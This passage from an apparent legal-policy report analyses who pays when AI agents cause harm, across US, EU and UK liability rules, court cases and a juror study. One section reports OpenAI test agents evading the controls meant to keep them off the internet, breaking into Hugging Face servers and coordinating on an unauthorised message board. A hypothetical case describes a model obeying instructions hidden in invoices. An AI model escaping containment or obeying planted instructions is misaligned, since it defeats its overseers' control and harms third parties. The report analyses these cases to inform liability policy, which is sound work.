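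| Rule | Provider finally pays | Integrator finally pays | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share reallocated | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several, but only for a company at least 51% at fault | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The rule in the last row is a common American compromise. Here it gives the tenant nothing extra, because no company's share of the fault reaches 51%. If the property company's share did, the company would be liable for the whole loss but still unable to pay it. A threshold does little for victims when the company with most of the fault cannot pay, which could easily happen if a small deployer uses an agent built by much larger companies.

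The victim's own conduct can matter more than how fault is split between the companies. Suppose the tenant heard dripping and did nothing, and the court assigns her 10% of the fault. Most American states would reduce her compensation by 10%, though many would bar her claim if her share reached 50% or 51%. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which even 1% of the fault would leave her with nothing. A business that kept no independent backup before an agent deleted its data could lose some or all of its compensation in the same way.

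An advantage of joint and several liability is that companies at fault bear the risk of insolvency. The tenant had no say in which heating software the building used, whereas the integrator chose its customers and could have required them to carry insurance. The objection is that a company can pay far more than its share of the fault. If the integrator were insolvent too, the provider would pay 100,000 for 20% of the fault, and much of that payment would be for conduct it couldn't control. Providers might respond by refusing to supply small businesses. The objection seems stronger when the victim is a business that chose the deployer and could have checked its finances than when the victim is a stranger.

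Neither rule helps the tenant if she can't prove that a solvent company was at fault. If the court found only the property company at fault, she would recover nothing under either rule.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The tenant would be in a better position in the EU if the agent reached the market late enough to be covered by the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent already on sale by then generally stays under the old rules.

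Under the directive, the integrator would be liable as the manufacturer of a defective agent. The model provider would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. When both are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. They can't reduce the tenant's claim by pointing to the frost warnings, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce liability for a defect. She could therefore recover the full 100,000 from either of them, despite the property company's insolvency.

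She would still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists disclosure duties and presumptions of defect among the main changes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. These rules would help her most against the model provider, whose test results she could not otherwise see.

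The rules also cover changes made after the sale. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) writes for other small Austrian businesses that build software, and he thinks the directive matters more to them than the AI Act does. He warns that they can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as they control the software. So a provider whose update makes a model defective can't defend itself by showing that the model was safe when the integrator bought it.

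However, the directive doesn't cover most of the losses that agents have caused so far. It compensates individuals, not companies, for injury, property damage and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. PocketOS couldn't use the directive to claim for its database, nor could stranded hotel guests use it to claim the cost of new rooms.

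EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least one is likely to be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria had finished consulting on a draft in November but had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes one, a victim there may have to rely on the old law, because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company.

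The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was meant for claims outside product liability. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a business harmed by an agent depends on its country's ordinary rules on fault and contracts.

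*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, but the centrist parties disagree about them. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, replies there that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Uuk has the better argument on compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company but the fine doesn't go to the victim.

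### Blaming the AI in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother's death. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to refund the difference. As *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, the tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

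The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It is also an easy case for the victim, since Moffatt was a customer and the chatbot was on the airline's own website. The decision didn't involve any company that supplied the chatbot, so it gives no guidance on how a deployer and its suppliers should share a loss.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a company that supplies employers with software for screening job applicants. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the software, and that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because he claimed that the employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. The court didn't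 decide whether Workday had discriminated. But the ruling means that a company in an integrator's position may be directly liable to the victim, even though its customer makes the hiring decision.

California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to every company in the chain, but it doesn't remove their other defences. In the heating case, the integrator couldn't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could still argue that the flood was unforeseeable or that the provider was more at fault. The tenant would still have to prove her case against each company.

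The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, took a similar view of English law in a draft legal statement on liability for AI harms, published in January 2026. The draft starts from the premise that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable, so a victim has to find a responsible person or company under ordinary rules such as contract and negligence law. The statement isn't binding, though English courts have relied on the group's earlier statement about cryptoassets. Under English law, wrongdoers who cause the same damage are generally jointly and severally liable, so the tenant could recover everything from one solvent company at fault.

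Few statutes say how the companies behind an AI system should share a loss. Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, does so for discrimination cases in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about somebody. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A court would still have the difficult task of deciding how much of a biased rejection came from the software and how much from the way the employer used it. The law doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as burst pipes or deleted databases.

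Trump administration officials would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But legal experts told Bloomberg it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

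Weil's warning is about cases where nobody intended the harm or was careless. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a careless company could still be liable for a break-in by its agent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Relying on lawsuits only works if the law is clear about whom victims can sue and what they have to prove, and new legislation may be the quickest way to make it clear.

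Two proposals in Congress would make developers liable under different standards. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so somebody would still have to show what limits were reasonable. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim could then recover from the model provider without working out which company in the chain had been careless. But the provider might have to pay for a deployer's mistakes unless it could recover the money from the deployer.

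### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the model provider, integrator and deployer, because it had trained the models, set up the environment in which they ran and given them their tasks. It can't blame another company in any of those roles, so the dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI was at fault.

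OpenAI doesn't dispute the main events. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and calls the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside investigation which found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board.

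OpenAI also concedes that it missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

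OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs took the same precautions as OpenAI, that may help it argue that it met the industry standard, but courts can find a whole industry's standard too low.

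The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its published account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. This matters because a company that detects a problem itself can more credibly claim it was monitoring its agents properly.

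OpenAI's phrase about hindsight bears on the central question in any negligence claim, which is what a reasonable company would have done in June with the information it had then. The alert of 27 June is more damaging than anything OpenAI learned in August, because someone looked at the activity and let the test continue. OpenAI could reply that nobody at the time understood what the message board meant. *Law at the Speed of AI* anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that a company only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. That argument will get stronger with each published accident, since the next company to test such agents will know about this one.

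The team that saw the message board in May knew things that the people handling a related security incident on 5 July didn't. Information is lost between companies in a similar way, but the legal consequences are different. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, so OpenAI can't easily excuse one team's decision by saying that another team had the facts. If separate companies had owned the model and the test environment, each might have had a much stronger argument that it didn't know what the other knew.

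Even if California wins, Hugging Face may not receive any money. The state is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the alleged conduct. Hugging Face would probably need its own lawsuit to recover the cost of the break-in. The EU's new product rules wouldn't help Hugging Face either, because it is a company and the OpenAI model that drove most of the attack was not on the market.

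### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

In the United States, juries often decide how much fault each party bears. An AI system can't be a defendant, but jurors may still think it deserves some of the blame, and that share must be assigned to someone else. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to test who receives it.

Each participant judged two of four invented accidents. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the person who managed the server had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user who instructed the AI, the company that supplied it, and the AI. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

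Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 36% put some blame on the AI for at least one. One participant gave the AI 65% of the blame for deleting data "without checking with anyone first", and wouldn't put any separate blame on the company that supplied the AI.

When participants had to move the AI's share, much of it went to the victim or the user. How often this happened depends on the comparison. Three participants started with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the supplier, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They then divided the AI's 15% differently:

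| Participant's second division | Victim | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Extra blame moves to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the supplier should absorb the AI's whole share of the blame, as an employer would for an employee, the second and third participants both moved blame to the wrong parties, and this happened in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If it is neutral for the other parties' shares to grow in proportion, only the third participant did so, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because the higher one includes participants who kept the other parties' relative shares the same. For a loss of 100,000, the third participant's reallocation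 would cut the victim's maximum compensation from 90,000 to 75,000.

Some of the shifts to users may have been reasonable. In two of the four stories, the supplier had not contributed to the harm, so it would make sense to move the AI's share of the blame to somebody else. But most of the blame placed on the AI came from the other two, where the supplier had contributed.

In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives the victim nothing at 50% fault. This tested whether participants would adjust their findings to get the payment they preferred. Only 10 of 258 judgements under those rules crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the compensation, and gave the same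 reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could introduce joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a company pay. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The exception would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements, because the victim's share of the blame still reduces the compensation.

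The experiment supports the proposal only weakly. Participants worked alone, heard no lawyers or witnesses and didn't know which party had money, whereas real jurors may well guess that an AI company is rich. Under a rule that makes a company liable for all the damages once its fault reaches 51%, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 6.8 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight shift the other way to about 15 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar compensation, though the states may have differed in other ways.

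The study also treats the company that trained the model and the company that supplied the finished system as one party. Nguyen and colleagues reason that both are likely to be corporations that can divide liability between themselves by contract. This is plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI, but less so for a small integrator. Treating the two as one party also leaves open how jurors would divide blame between a business they have heard of and a model provider several steps removed from the harm. If jurors tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident, as the idea of the moral crumple zone suggests, they might put nearly all the fault on the insolvent property company, and under proportionate liability the tenant in the flooded flat would then recover almost nothing.

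## Who should carry which duty?

If jurors blame whoever was closest to the accident, the deployer bears most of the responsibility by default. Some lawyers and regulators think this is roughly right. Others would put more responsibility on the model provider, divide it according to what each company knows and can do, name one accountable company in advance, or pool the cost of accidents.

Two difficult cases help compare these proposals. The first is the hypothetical booking agent that cancelled forty rooms instead of three. In the same week, the provider had updated the model and the integrator had started sending it longer lists, and nobody had tested the two changes together.

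The other example, also invented, involves a five-person bookkeeping firm. The firm downloads a free model and uses free software to connect the model to clients' bank accounts, so that the agent can pay their bills. Months later, researchers discover that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in invoices. The model's maker posts a warning and a corrected version on its website, but has no list of who downloaded the old one. The firm never sees the warning, and its agent sends 40,000 of a client's money to a fraudster.

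### The deployer or the model provider?

The deployer chooses the agent's task, decides what the agent can access and deals with the people it affects. The bookkeeping firm decided to let a model make payments, and its client knows to call the firm. Reed and colleagues think regulators have to treat the business that uses an agent as primarily responsible. They claim only that the business governs the service in which the agent acts for it, not that it can control everything the agent does.

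*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a similar idea from three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. They compare AI systems to dogs in medieval English law, which made owners answer for dangerous animals. New York City's business chatbot told users that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve rat-nibbled cheese. Nobody at City Hall wrote those answers, but under the researchers' proposal the organisation behind the chatbot would have to correct them and compensate anyone harmed.

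The comparison to dogs is less helpful when an agent has several owners, since a dog usually has one. Even the Harvard researchers hold both hospitals and manufacturers accountable for the more dangerous systems, the "pit bulls". Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that a deployer may have little control over the risks it takes on.

A model provider knows its model best and usually has more money than its customers. Participants in a Singapore discussion, summarised in Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, added that a single repair to a model can reach every product that uses it. They also debated whether a model is more like a raw material or a component. A brake manufacturer answers for a faulty brake because it made the design choices, while the company that supplied the steel rarely does. A model seems closer to the brake, because providers decide through training how cautiously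 it acts and what it refuses to do.

Participants at the roundtable also compared model providers to a university, which isn't responsible for what its graduates do. This comparison is weaker because a model, unlike a graduate, can't answer for its own conduct.

Providers will often say that they couldn't have foreseen the strange series of events that led to an accident. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. But a provider that had to pay for every accident would probably raise its prices for everyone, including companies that only use the model to summarise emails.

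### Dividing the duties

Reed and colleagues would give the deployer's suppliers duties too, based on how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) that the companies in the chain should be accountable for evaluating and reducing the different risks that arise at each stage.

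In the hotel case, the provider updated the model and could have announced the change. The integrator introduced the longer lists and could have tested them with the new model. The deployer made neither change, but it controlled the booking platform and could have capped cancellations.

A company can reasonably object that it couldn't have foreseen that particular failure. In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) respond that what it has to foresee is the hazard behind the failure. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as the result of a whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology. A hazard is a set of dangerous conditions, and one wrong output is only a symptom of it. Anyone in the business could have predicted trouble from two untested changes in one week and an agent with no limit on cancellations, even though nobody could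 have predicted which rooms the agent would cancel.

Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, gives the example of companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Fraser thinks this danger was fairly easy to foresee, even though the companies couldn't predict each message. Some had marketed their chatbots to people with mental illness, made them available to children and let users choose abusive personalities. People have also known since the 1960s that users grow attached to even very simple chatbots.

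Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides responsibility by tracing the choices people made at each stage, from the model's training goal to the user's instructions. The more specifically a company intended an output, the more responsible the company is for it. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer doesn't choose any particular roll, but it chooses the shape of the die, so it should know roughly how often a bad result will come up. If the bad result is rare and the manufacturer clearly warns about it, Hilbert thinks some responsibility can pass to the person who rolls.

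Dividing responsibility in this way takes a lot of information. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, so that liability for a failure in a layer can fall on whoever controls it. The register would have prevented the confusion over who owned Cursor, but it would help less in the hotel case, where no single layer failed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that the boundaries between companies are often unclear for general-purpose AI, which makes it harder to divide responsibility and more expensive to supervise the companies.

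### Naming one company in advance

Britain has chosen a simpler arrangement for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence, and a public register names it. A vehicle's authorisation takes effect only once the register lists it, so no car can legally drive itself before somebody has accepted responsibility for it.

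In the government's consultation paper, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, "enough money" means the company must be able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators and cover any penalties or compensation orders. It might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance.

The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. She must still take over when the car properly signals her to, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone only if the car gives her enough time to take over, and the Act also requires the government to address that timing.

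The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives duties to two companies when a car has no responsible person inside. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* compare the second company, a licensed operator, to a bus operator. The operator tracks, maintains and insures the vehicles, and responds to problems during a journey. The division between the two companies is close to that between an integrator and a deployer. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false safety information. Separate inspectors investigate accidents to prevent future ones, without deciding who was to blame.

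Victims can get compensation before the regulator establishes what went wrong. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, insurers will pay other road users under a 2018 law, and the government can also order the named companies to compensate people if the companies break the rules.

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended this system after a four-year review, so it has had more scrutiny than any of the proposals for agents. But there is no evidence yet on whether it works. Digital Policy Alert reports that rules on permits for passenger services took effect in May 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the rest.

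The Act's approach would also be harder to apply to AI agents. The Act can require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver because the car has one job, whereas an office agent might both write software and pay invoices. Reed and colleagues themselves say that rules for self-driving vehicles are too specific to support general conclusions. The police can also stop an unregistered car, but they are unlikely to notice an unregistered agent on a bookkeeper's computer.

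### Pooling the cost

Hilbert suggests three American models for harms that are hard to trace. Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, makes companies that contributed to the pollution pay, and any company that says it owes less has to prove it. The vaccine injury programme collects a tax on every dose and compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool.

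These programmes solve different problems. Under Superfund, the government still looks for the polluters but does not have to prove each one's exact share. The vaccine programme can pay even when the cause of an injury remains uncertain. Hilbert reports that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

A fund for AI agents could work like the vaccine programme. If a million businesses each paid 20 a year, it would collect 20 million, enough to cover 500 losses the size of the bookkeeping client's. But the vaccine programme has an official list of injuries, and there is no comparable list of accidents involving agents. A customer who regretted a purchase might claim that the agent had made a mistake, and the fund would have to investigate.

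A flat charge also gives companies no reason to be careful. Insurance is better here because an insurer can charge more if an agent's limits are easy to bypass. Leung and colleagues' scoring scheme, which gave PocketOS zero, could help set the price. According to Norhashim, though, the Singapore participants noted that insurance works best with good information about the risks, and worried that insured companies might take risk management less seriously.

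### The two cases compared

For the hotel case, the table assumes that the integrator is the named company.

| Proposal | Who acts beforehand | Who answers afterwards | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer first | Deployer caps cancellations and retests | Deployer | A joint test of the two changes, if nobody tells the deployer about them |
| Provider first | Provider tests updates on long lists and announces them | Provider | The integrator's change, which the provider never sees |
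| Divided duties | Provider announces; integrator tests the combination; deployer sets the cap | Each company for its own task | Compensation, if a court finds that all three took reasonable care |
| One named company | Integrator, with whatever help it can get from the others | Integrator | Precautions that the provider refuses to take |
| Pooled cost | Nobody in particular, unless an insurer insists | Nobody; the fund pays | Prevention and an explanation |

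Dividing the duties and naming the integrator are the only proposals that give the missing test to a company able to do it. Dividing the duties has the advantage of also covering the provider. However, Reed and colleagues accept that a failure can result from several choices that were all "reasonable on their own terms". Fraser and Suzor's approach makes such cases rarer, since a company that ignores a dangerous arrangement hasn't been reasonable. Naming the integrator may be more dependable in practice, because the integrator can't then say that it expected somebody else to do the test.

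The bookkeeping case comes out differently.

| Proposal | Who acts beforehand | Who answers afterwards | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer first | Firm approves new payees and looks for warnings | Firm | The client's loss, if the firm can't pay |
| Provider first | Provider tests for hidden instructions before release | Provider | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Divided duties | Provider tests and publishes warnings; firm looks for them and approves new payees | Each for what it neglected | The firm's share, if it can't pay |
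| One named company | Firm, if it qualifies, or another company that vouches for the agent | That company | Firms that never apply |
| Pooled cost | Nobody in particular | Nobody; the fund pays | Prevention, and a way to charge for a free model |

The provider's repair doesn't reach the firm, so the best argument for putting the provider first fails here. The provider could still have tested the model more thoroughly before releasing it. It could also offer to email safety warnings to people who download the model, although these wouldn't reach anyone who got a copy from somebody else.

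Farrar says responsibility is diffuse for open models that thousands of developers copy and modify, which the Harvard researchers compare to wild foxes. That is true of the model in general, but the firm owned the copy that paid the fraudster. It could have required a person to approve each new payee, which would probably have taken a few minutes a week and would have protected the firm whatever model it used. So the deployer is the natural choice to carry the duty of prevention in this case, even though it knows the least about the model.

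A party with no money is a poor choice to pay compensation. Requiring insurance for any business that lets an agent move other people's money would help, without making it necessary to charge for the free model. Hilbert also sees pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability, not a replacement.

Under the British system, the bookkeeping firm might not qualify as the named company. It would then have to stop using the agent for payments or find a larger company to vouch for it. This closes the gap by preventing some small firms from using free models. That restriction may be reasonable for payments but would be excessive for an agent that sorts email.

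### Can providers foresee how people will use a model?

Whether a use was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. After the PocketOS accident, a victim's lawyer would say that a coding agent deleted something it shouldn't have, which anyone could have foreseen. The provider's lawyer would say that the agent found a token for managing web domains in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which hardly anyone could have foreseen.

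*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI makes unusual errors that existing legal categories don't fit, and proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure. Developers would then need good records of how they built their systems. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law for component suppliers and considers both whether a supplier should foresee specific uses and how far each company took part in the harm.

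Anthropic's warning about stray credentials is better evidence than either argument, because Anthropic described this kind of behaviour without knowing anything about PocketOS. The warning is enough to support a duty for providers to test for such behaviour and warn customers, but it doesn't show that a provider could decide how many hotel rooms an agent should be allowed to cancel.

### Can deployers inspect what they buy?

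On the public evidence, deployers mostly can't check whether an agent is safe. Few integrators publish safety tests of their agents, and a deployer usually can't see what passes between the scaffold and the model.

A deployer could demand more information in its contract. Reed and colleagues point out that this only works if the deployer can specify what it needs to know and the supplier understands the request. They also expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents, because agents' unexpected actions are hard to predict.

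British financial regulation offers some evidence that a rule can strengthen the buyer's position. A financial firm that outsources its computing must ensure that the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, this requirement led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. The British Treasury can also bring a supplier under direct supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. A supervised supplier must assess itself every year and take part in tests of how it would handle an incident. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model providers to become candidates for this supervision as banks come to depend on them.

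Those suppliers had good reason to keep banks as customers, but a five-person firm has much less influence. The bookkeeping firm could in theory inspect its free model more closely than a bank can inspect a commercial one, since it has the whole model on its computer. But the model is billions of numbers, and nobody at the firm would know what to look for. Norhashim's report suggests that access to a model's inner workings could reduce the developer's liability. That seems fair only when the deployer has engineers who can use the access.

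### Does naming one company make the others careless?

A company that loses nothing when an agent causes harm has less reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves an agent's last step and is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Economic models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy differ on how serious this problem would be, and nobody has tested either model on real AI companies.

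A law can avoid much of the problem by giving one company a duty without excusing the others. The British Act does this by giving the operator of a driverless vehicle its own duties. Joint liability for defective products works similarly after an accident, because the victim has somebody to claim from and the other companies still have a reason to be careful.

### When everyone shares the duty

Thompson's objection to such arrangements is that nobody is likely to act on a duty that everyone shares. Engineers have a good reply, that safety measures should overlap so that one can fail without causing a disaster. *Engineering a Safer World*, a talk from a 2026 conference on AI safety, argues that a disaster such as an explosion or crash never has a single root cause, and that there are always several processes that could have prevented it.

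Both sides can be right, depending on what the companies do. Suppose three companies each check an agent's dangerous actions, and their misses are independent. If each check misses 10% of the actions, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if each company relaxes because the others are checking, and misses half, one in eight gets through, which is worse than the one in ten that a single careful company would miss.

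Overlapping duties therefore need separate owners. If the rule is only that everyone must protect the database, each company is likely to rely on the others. A rule that requires Railway to delay every deletion by 48 hours and PocketOS to remove powerful credentials from the agent's files is much harder to ignore. Either precaution might have saved the data, but neither company could use the other's precaution as an excuse for skipping its own. The precautions also fail for different reasons, unlike two checks by models that share blind spots.

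The bookkeeping firm has no integrator and no contact with its model provider, but it could share the work with the bank that handles its agent's payments. The bank could hold the first large payment to any new payee for a day and ask the client to confirm it. It would not need to know that an agent had sent the payment or which model the agent used.
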